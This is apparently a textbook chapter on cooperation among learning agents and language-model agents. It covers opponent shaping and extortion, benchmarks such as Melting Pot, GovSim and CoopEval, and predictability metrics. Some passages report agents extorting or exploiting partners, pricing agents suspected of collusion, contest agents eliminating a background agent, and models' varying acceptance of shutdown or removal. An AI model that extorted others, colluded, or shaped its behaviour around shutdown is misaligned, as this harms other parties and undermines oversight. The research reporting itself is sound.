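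Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner's next learning step. It assumes that this step is Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the partner's learning rate. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can differentiate through it, which gives the update

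θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ]

The first term is the ordinary learning update. The second measures how a change in θ₁ would alter the partner's learning step and how that would affect the agent's return.

Here is a small example. In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first agent cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperated and b after it defected, and the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Their average payoffs per round are

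V₁ = 2q + 1 − [b + (a − b)q]

V₂ = 2[b + (a − b)q] + 1 − q

Let a, b and q all start at 0.5. An ordinary learner's gradients for a and b are both −0.5, so it cooperates less after either of its partner's moves. The partner's gradient is 2(a − b) − 1 = −1, so it cooperates less too, and both move towards defection.

A LOLA agent also considers that raising a by a small amount adds 2η times that amount to the partner's next step, while raising b subtracts as much. Each unit of q is worth 2 to the agent at this point, so the second term is 4η for a and −4η for b. With η = 0.25, the totals are −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for a and −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 for b. The agent therefore cooperates more after cooperation and much less after defection, which is a first step towards tit-for-tat.

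In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. The LOLA pairs earned an average of 1.94 a round on the scale used here. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned 1.72 and its opponent, an ordinary learner, earned 1.46.

LOLA needs the partner's policy parameters, payoffs, learning rule and learning rate to calculate its update. It can estimate the policy from the partner's moves, but this works less well. In the Coin Game, where agents harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and 60% when they had to estimate them. When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant"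 because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself.

Shaping can be unfair. Suppose the first agent in the example sets b = 0 and a = 0.6. The partner's gradient is then 0.2, so it learns to always cooperate and earns 1.2, slightly more than the 1 it would get by always defecting. The first agent earns 2.4. This is called extortion, and it is the best strategy against a partner that learns without detecting that it is being shaped.

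### From LOLA to agents that need only their own history

Later methods required the shaping agent to know progressively less. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS, 2022) treats each episode as one move in a longer game during which the partner keeps learning. The agent can then learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes the partner. SHAPER (2024) does the same with a single network that remembers earlier episodes.

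Advantage Alignment, from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, is simple enough for large networks. It replaces the agent's advantage A₁ (how much better than expected an action did) with

A*₁(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

The bracket is positive if the agent has done well recently, and A₂ is the partner's advantage. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and benefits the partner by 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. A bracket of 2 gives −1 + 3.6 = 2.6, so the agent learns to help, while a bracket of −2 gives −4.6, so it learns not to. The derivation assumes that the partner maximises its own return and chooses actions by the same exponential formula as smooth Q-learning.

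In Commons Harvest, the method scored 1.63 and the next-best method 0.94, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1. Duque and colleagues reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. In a bargaining game, they also found that agents trained to maximise the sum of rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate, so selfish agents exploited them. This is a serious weakness of shared rewards when outsiders can join the group.

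In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models. Several open models started out fairly cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy in all three games tested. With Advantage Alignment, the models cooperated with each other and resisted a greedy agent that trained against them. The method needs the other agents' advantages only during training.

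In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents without a special shaping rule. The agents use the full history of the current game to adapt to their partner as they play, much as a language model adapts to its prompt. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple partners with randomly chosen policies, without being told which it faced. The agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

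Weis and colleagues traced this result to extortion. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt quickly, which makes it easy to extort. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating. Agents that trained only with each other, or learned at the start of each game whom they were facing, ended in mutual defection because they had no reason to learn to adapt.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find a learning rule, DUOS, that uses only the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. When DUOS played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed these games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1%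 of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time. Yet two copies of DUOS eventually cooperated with each other 99.8% of the time, so a test with copies would have missed the exploitation. In the Coin Game, the search found nothing better than an ordinary learning rule, so there is little evidence yet that this approach works beyond very small games.

| Method | What it needs to know about the partner |
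|---|---|
| LOLA (2017) | Policy, payoffs, learning rule and learning rate |
| M-FOS (2022) | Policy in simple games, rewards in the Coin Game |
| SHAPER (2024) | Only what happened in past play |
| Advantage Alignment (2024) | Advantages, during training only |
| In-context adaptation (2026) | Only what has happened in the current game |
| DUOS (2026) | Only the partner's moves |

A regulator can't prevent shaping by keeping the agents' code and rewards secret, since the newest methods need neither.

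### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another through play alone. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose its move by producing a single word or letter. They played five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner received only the latest moves and updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper also received a count of all earlier outcomes, and it updated only after the fifth episode, to maximise its total reward over all five. This meant it could learn to give up reward early if that made the other agent easier to exploit later.

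After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
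| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then reduced it again. It succeeded whether the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not have the same effect.

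The exploitation results probably overstate the danger. The partner earned 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, a mistake that a better learner would correct. The kind of extortion described above never leaves the partner with less than 1. A larger model that explores more, or reasons about the game before moving, might be much harder to exploit.

The two cooperative results also support different conclusions. In the stag hunt, where 90% of the ordinary pairs had settled for hare, a self-interested shaper brought both agents to the best outcome. In the last row, the experimenters raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until mutual cooperation was its best outcome. That result shows that a shaper whose rewards favor cooperation can teach a selfish agent to cooperate, but not that a selfish shaper would do so.

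### What a rule-maker can do without owning an agent

A platform or regulator that can't retrain the agents can still help them enforce cooperation. The most basic step is to keep identities stable. If an agent can return under a new name after each defection, and others trust newcomers, it earns 3 every round instead of 2. Charging a registration fee above 1 or tying each account to a verified operator would remove the gain.

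Tying records to the operator also avoids the question of what counts as the same agent, because the operator is responsible for all its copies, however the models regard them. Developers can copy a language model or split one conversation into several, and models don't treat these cases consistently. Perrault and Wilder (2026) found in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that GPT Sol 5.6 would often accept being shut down to benefit a copy described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

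The next step is to publish each agent's history, including whom it defected against. In the same study, telling models that future partners would see their decisions made GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 more generous but made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which was already very cooperative. The setting was openly artificial, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real transactions.

However, sellers can also use histories to spot and punish anyone who undercuts the others, which critics already suspect some pricing agents of doing. A marketplace that wants to prevent collusion should therefore publish records of fraud or late delivery, but delay or withhold detailed prices. The pressure that led Weis and colleagues' agents to cooperate disappeared when the agents knew in advance whom they faced, and it is unclear whether histories would also weaken it.

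Finally, the platform can keep a shared log of sanctions (complaints, refusals to trade and low ratings), which lets agents learn a norm from far more cases than they would see themselves. Each entry should include what led to the sanction, because agents also attack each other for selfish reasons, as they did over berries and apples. The platform should review the log regularly from the start, while it is still easy to change what the agents are learning to punish.

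## Testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that have learned to enforce cooperation with particular partners may not cooperate with new ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained some agents in Commons Harvest to maximise the group's average reward and others to maximise their own. With their training partners, the agents with a shared reward earned 65.7 each on average and the selfish agents 16.3. In one test with unfamiliar partners, the agents with a shared reward earned 13.4, less than the selfish agents' 15.9.

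Training scores can mislead because an agent trained only with cooperative partners never learns to deal with a defector. An agent that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with cooperators behave identically as long as everyone cooperates, so they get the same training score. Pairing agents from different training runs (cross-play) is a partial check, but partners trained by the same method may have the same weaknesses. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) use the term "social generalisation" for the wider ability to cope with unfamiliar social situations, which can involve both familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

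### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot measures this ability. Its tests have four parts:

- **Substrate**: the map and rules of the game, such as how quickly apples regrow. Developers may train their agents in it for as long as they like.
- **Focal population**: the agents under test.
- **Background population**: the unfamiliar partners, which the testers train separately and the focal agents first meet in the test.
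- **Scenario**: a substrate plus a background population, with a set number of places for each side. The focal agents have no access to it in training, and they don't learn during the test.

The testers create many of the background agents by rewarding them for particular events and then linking the resulting behaviours with a short program. In Cleanup, for example, one of these agents cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

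The proportion of focal agents also matters. A maker of self-driving cars can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and a policy that works in one case may fail in the other. In "visitor" scenarios, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with existing conventions. In "resident" scenarios, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating when strangers arrive. A third type of scenario uses only copies of a single focal agent. For example, a Cleanup team of two agents that always clean and five that always pick apples does well in training, but seven copies of an apple picker earn nothing because none of them cleans.

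The main result is the focal agents' average return R, rescaled separately for each scenario:

score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

R_worst usually comes from an agent that acts at random. R_best usually comes from an "exploiter", a selfish agent that the testers train on that scenario. If these agents earn 10 and 50, a return of 40 gives a score of 0.75.

This rescaling inflated scores in a version of the Coin Game, where the random agent's return was a large negative number. Suppose the random agent gets −90 and the best agent gets 10. An agent that never cooperates and earns 0 then scores 0.9. Agapiou and colleagues report that all their agents scored well in this game, although none had learned to cooperate.

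### From the first results to the contest

In 2021, the general-purpose learning method V-MPO did best on average, ahead of OPRE, a method designed for groups of agents, and the older A3C. In 2022, a modified A3C came first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think A3C rose mainly because they had added a component to it that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which method better produces cooperation.

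Training for the group's reward had mixed results. In 2021 it was the only approach that clearly beat random behaviour in Cleanup, and it usually left the background agents better off. In the stag hunt, however, two of the methods produced group-reward agents that scored about as well as selfish agents in training but closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Selfish training averaged higher across all games in both years, but in 2022 training for the group's reward did best in Cleanup, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. The agents and many of the scenarios had changed by then, so it is hard to say why the stag hunt results differed.

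A 2023 contest opened the test to outside teams. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios in four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents, but the winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learned behaviour. Its designers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, including a way to tell focal agents from background agents.

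The background agents' returns didn't count towards the ranking, and high-scoring teams often left these agents with low returns. In one recording, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent and then divide the territory between them. The top two teams also ranked highly because they did well in a few games, and they did badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of social welfare.

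In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries using labels for the abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. High-scoring entries did especially well on scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and conventions. Some abilities were tested in only a few scenarios, so the entries' ability profiles are rough, but they fit what the organisers saw in the recordings.

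Melting Pot's games are still in use, for example in the 2026 tests of language models in Commons Harvest and Cleanup.

### GovSim

Language models can read a game's rules and talk to each other, so researchers have also built text-based tests. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If together they take more than half of the stock, it shrinks, and if it falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

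Each model played five runs of each scenario, or 15 in total. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept the resource alive for the full 12 months. The other five did so at least once:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |

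When agents could not talk to each other, the more successful models overused the resource by 22% more. A line telling agents how much they could take in total without shrinking the stock extended survival by an average of four months across the models. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the extra line, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably.

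Newer models have not solved the problem. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version where each agent needs 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. When the lake could feed everyone, groups without laws completed all 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5% of runs. Groups that could write and vote on their own laws avoided starvation in 75%, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When fish became scarce, at most 5% of groups succeeded, with or without laws. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, so it provides little evidence about them.

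Most of these tests give every agent the same power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents with equal power kept a shared pool near its capacity, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal. A platform where some agents can overrule others should therefore include that inequality in its tests.

### The Concordia contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest took place in 2024 and used Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe their actions in ordinary language. Contestants' agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike, agree on a pub, negotiate an alliance between villages, and play classic dilemmas on a reality show. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and could write only the surrounding program, which handles functions such as memory and planning.

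*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents from 25 teams averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five clearly outperformed a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

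Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had adapted the agents to those scenarios. The contest is good evidence that clever programming around a weak model generalises poorly, but it provides little evidence about the far more capable models that companies use in late 2026.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

More capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that found models trained to reason before answering cooperated less and were more likely to free-ride on others' contributions.

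Newer results from Tewolde and colleagues suggest that reasoning no longer affects how often models cooperate. In their one-shot games, recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its decisions, but it still free-rode about 80% of the time in the public-goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that recent models behave alike because developers now train all new models on text produced by reasoning models.

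The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, which in these games means defecting. The result therefore shows that the models can find the selfish answer when a user asks for it, but not that they would free-ride under other instructions.

### CoopEval

If capable agents defect in one-shot games, the rules around the game become more important. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of changing the rules in four dilemmas:

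- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with the payoffs used in earlier sections.
- **Public-goods game**, with three players and a fund that multiplies contributions by 1.5.
- **Traveller's dilemma**: two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 4 against 5 earns 6, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2.
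- **Trust game**: the first player decides whether to invest, and the second whether to share. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second gets 20 and the first nothing if the second keeps everything. Without trust, both end up with 4.

The four mechanisms were repeated play with the same partner, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repeated play and reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. In one version, agents saw only a new partner's past games, and in another they also saw the past games of that partner's partners. Agents wrote the mediators and contracts and voted on which proposal to use.

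The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers ran every possible match-up, with three repeats, except under reputation, where partners keep changing. Each model made more than 8,500 decisions.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more than average become more common over 1,000 steps.

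| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's past only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best. The models wrote the contract terms themselves, unlike in the earlier experiments with formal contracts. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing a best choice whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 50–67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%.

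Cooperation fell by almost half or more when partners changed, even though agents could see a new partner's record. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the gap comes from how the models play. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. The models apparently don't use reputation well, so publishing histories may not be enough to sustain cooperation on a platform.

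Selection reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism, because it removed the more cooperative GPT-4o. With a mechanism, it raised cooperation to nearly 100%, as models that used the mechanism badly became rare. This is encouraging for platforms whose users switch to whichever model earns more. But the simulation included only six fixed models, and a more serious test would add a new agent trained to exploit the rules.

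### Common pitfalls

**A model can score well by exploiting weak partners.** In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, with some partners that were overly generous or made mistakes. That was more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. After selection, it earned 1.00. In one public-goods example, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best to second-worst as the mix of partners changed. Testers should always report what the partners earned as well.

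Claude 3 Opus survived for an average of 6.9 months in GovSim, but seven of its 15 runs lasted all 12 months. The other eight must have collapsed after about 2.4 months on average, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any single run.

**A few runs give only weak evidence.** GPT-4o's eight successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true survival rate from about 30% to 75%, so the table doesn't show that it was better than Claude 3 Opus. Curvo and colleagues used three runs per set-up in their replication, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still used five per condition in GovSim. If a group collapses in 20% of runs, a set of three runs will include no collapse about half the time, and a set of five about a third of the time.

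**The game may have appeared in the model's training data.** The models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because it appears often in their training data. In GovSim, models did better in the lake scenario than in the pasture or river scenarios, although the arithmetic was the same. Testers should present the same payoffs in several unfamiliar stories and check that the results agree.

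**The prompt may contain the answer.** The extra line in GovSim states the sustainable catch, so an agent that follows it may not have worked out the limit itself. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the line and the conversation for this reason. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In Rehm's study, one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

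A test of cooperation may not contain a social dilemma. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a pilot with 540 agents in a shared-resource game where every agent received all it requested, so no agent could affect another. As the paper states, the pilot doesn't test cooperation or free-riding. Before running a test, a tester should draw the game's Schelling diagram to check that individual and collective interests conflict.

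### A test plan

Suppose a platform wants to approve an agent that will work in groups of five. It could use these partners:

| Partners | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Whether the behaviour works if everyone adopts it |
| Agents from other training runs and developers | Reliance on private conventions |
| Agents that always cooperate | Exploitation of others |
| Agents that always defect | Vulnerability to exploitation |
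| Agents that cooperate only if others do | Ability to build and keep mutual cooperation |
| A selfish newcomer who joins halfway through | Whether established cooperation survives |

For each of the second to fifth rows, the platform should run two versions, one with four tested agents and one partner, and one with one tested agent and four partners. These eight conditions, plus the copies and the newcomer, make ten. The developer shouldn't see the final partners in advance, or it could write special rules for them, as the contest winner did for each game.

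In each condition, the platform should record:

- the average return of the tested agents
- the average return of the partners, compared with what they earn when a simple conditional cooperator takes the tested agents' places
- the return of the worst-off agent
- the share of runs that collapse, by a definition chosen before the test
- any harm to people outside the group.

An evaluation should report its results separately for each condition, because in a combined score a good result with one kind of partner can offset a dangerous result with another.

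Sixty independent runs per condition, or 600 in total, is a reasonable minimum. If none of the 60 runs collapses, the collapse rate in that condition is probably below 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Sixty runs per version are enough to detect a rise in survival from 50% to 75% about four times out of five. If a single collapse would be very harmful, the platform needs about 300 runs without a collapse to lower the 5% limit to 1%.

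With language models, each run should start with an empty memory. The platform should divide the runs among at least three stories with the same payoffs and use two neutral wordings of the instructions. With agents trained from scratch, repeated episodes from one training run aren't independent evidence about the training method. If the developer plans to retrain the agents regularly, the platform should spread the 60 episodes over at least ten training runs and report each run separately. With ten runs, the platform still has a 35% chance of missing a fault that affects one training run in ten, so it should test each new version again before release.

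## Measuring how predictable trained agents are

The usual measure of an agent's predictability is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about its next action for an observer who has studied its past behaviour. Cooperation tests record how much agents earn and how often the group collapses, but not how well a forklift driver could predict which way the robot ahead will turn.

### The entropy rate

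Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If an agent turns left with probability p, whatever it did before, each turn carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

An agent that turns left half the time and right the other half has an entropy of 1 bit per choice. The entropy falls to 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits if the agent turns left 95% of the time, and to zero if it always turns left.

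Most behaviour also depends on the current situation. If all policies are fixed, the states form a Markov chain, in which state y follows state x with probability P(x, y). Let μ(x) be the share of time spent in x in the long run. The entropy rate is then

h = −Σ over x of μ(x) · Σ over y of P(x, y) · log₂ P(x, y)

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the local entropy of state x, and the formula averages it over all states. Suppose a robot reaches a fork on one step in four and picks a side at random, but otherwise follows a corridor. Its entropy rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 bits per step.

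Overall action frequencies can make an agent look less predictable than it is. An agent that repeats its last turn 95% of the time turns left half the time in the long run. Its entropy would be 1 bit per turn if calculated from those frequencies alone, but its entropy rate is 0.29 bits per turn because each turn depends on the last.

For two agents, the joint entropy shows how far their choices depend on each other. If each agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, their joint entropy is 2 bits when they choose independently and 1 bit when they always match, because either choice then reveals the other. The difference between the sum of their separate entropies and the joint entropy measures their coordination, which is 0 bits when they choose independently and 1 bit when they always match. If they match 95% of the time, the joint entropy is 1.29 bits and the difference is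 0.71 bits.

The gap is an imperfect measure of coordination. Two agents that both always turn left are perfectly coordinated, but their actions have no entropy, so the gap is zero. Two agents that obey the same traffic light have a gap even if neither responds to the other.

### Training agents to be predictable

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives agents no reason to be predictable, and many methods reward randomness to encourage exploration. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, propose predictability-aware reinforcement learning (PARL), which maximises

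expected return − k · h

where k sets how much reward the agent should give up for a lower entropy rate.

Local entropy depends on the agent's own policy, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. PARL replaces it with the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has chosen its action u:

s(x, u) = −Σ over y of P(x, u, y) · log P(x, u, y)

The agent learns this term from experience:

1. It trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
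2. It uses the squared prediction error to estimate the variance of the next state. If the errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm of this variance is the entropy, up to a constant.
3. A second critic estimates how much entropy will follow from each action, as an ordinary critic does for reward.
4. Each policy update follows the gradient of the return minus k times the gradient of the entropy.

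The replacement for the entropy rate ignores randomness in the agent's own choices, so an agent that acts at random in a deterministic environment still gets a perfect score of zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that any deterministic policy that minimises the replacement also minimises the true entropy rate, and that such a policy exists. Developers should therefore turn off random action choice before deployment, or at least measure the true rate.

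In one test, the agent had to get past moving obstacles. It could switch them off, but it would then earn 0.95 instead of 1 at the goal. Ordinary PPO agents tried to dodge the obstacles, while PARL agents consistently switched them off. In another test, PARL agents walked around a slippery area that PPO agents crossed.

The table shows average rewards for three simulated walking robots, with entropy rates in brackets. The entropy rates can be negative because positions and angles are continuous, so only the differences matter.

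| Robot | PPO (k = 0) | k = 0.05 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,414 (−0.16) | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,212 (−1.98) |
| Ant | 3,014 (0.52) | 3,185 (0.27) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 1,218 (−6.44) |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 (0.82) | 5,116 (0.27) | 5,687 (−0.37) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

A small k reduced reward little or not at all, and the apparent gains may be noise, since results varied widely. At k = 0.5, two of the three robots lost about 60% of their reward. The ant's episodes lasted longer than under PPO, but it earned only a third as much reward per step, so it probably became predictable largely by moving less.

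In a driving simulator, PARL cars similarly slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k = 1, total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because episodes lasted longer, but reward per step fell by about 9%. The entropy estimates come from the agents' own prediction models, so they don't show that a human driver would find the cars easier to predict.

All these experiments had a single learner, and there appears to be no published test of PARL with several agents learning at once. PARL may not work in that setting, because each agent's prediction model would go out of date as the others learned, and an agent might reduce its own uncertainty in ways that harm the others. Switching off obstacles is harmless, but the equivalent in Commons Harvest would be removing rivals with the beam.

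The closest multi-agent work uses robots that plan their paths instead of learning them. In *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024), each robot applies a prediction model to itself to estimate what the others expect it to do, and its planner penalizes plans that depart from that estimate. The robots found paths that scored better on the planning objective, with less planning effort. In tests with recorded human drivers, the method helped even when only one car used it. When others have to react to an agent, meeting their expectations seems a better aim than low entropy, but it depends on the model's predictions resembling what the others expect.

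### When a group is easier to forecast than its members

Predicting every agent's move is at least as hard as predicting one agent's move, because joint entropy is never lower than the entropy of any single member. But many rules concern only totals, which can be easier to predict than individual moves. If two robots always turn in opposite directions, and each is equally likely to turn left or right, each robot's move has 1 bit of entropy, but exactly one robot turns left every time. Totals become harder to predict when agents copy each other. If 1,000 agents independently choose left or right with equal probability, the number turning left is between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time, but if they all make the same choice, it is either 0 or 1,000.

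Interaction can also make the final outcome more certain than any agent's first choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and they remember their last five encounters. The table shows results for GPT-4o with two words between which a single agent had no preference.

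| Group size | Chance of agreeing on the favoured word | Uncertainty about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 72.0% | 0.86 bits |
| 100 | 98.1% | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 100% | About 0 bits |

To reach these sizes, the researchers ran simulations using the model's measured choice probabilities, and the simulations closely matched direct runs. Early luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one it averages out, so a slight bias towards one word decides the outcome instead.

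An auditor who tested agents only individually could wrongly predict which option a group would prefer. In tests with one pair of words, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

### A thousand agents agreeing without instructions

*AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026) reports a related experiment. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the method. Half the agents start with option A and half with option B, and neither option is better. One randomly chosen agent at a time sees what all the others currently support and chooses again. The agents have no memory, get no reward for agreeing, and are not told to agree.

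Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing A approximately followed

P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]

Physicists use the same law for the atoms in a simple model of a magnet. Only β, the "majority force", differs between models. If 60% of agents support A, then m = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent chooses A with probability 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority grows. The threshold between shrinking and growing is β = 1.

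Complete agreement needs a stronger force. When nearly everyone supports A, each agent still picks B with probability about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters on average. This number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so agreement eventually becomes practically unreachable. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The direct evidence at that size is limited, since the preprint's measurements of GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement include only one run with 1,000 agents. These models are old, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so current models may have much higher limits.

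AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with the supposed human limit of 150 to 200 people for maintaining a group without rigid rules. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, rightly urges caution, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices. The choices also had no correct answer and no consequences, so the experiment is good evidence that the agents follow the majority, but not that they can work together.

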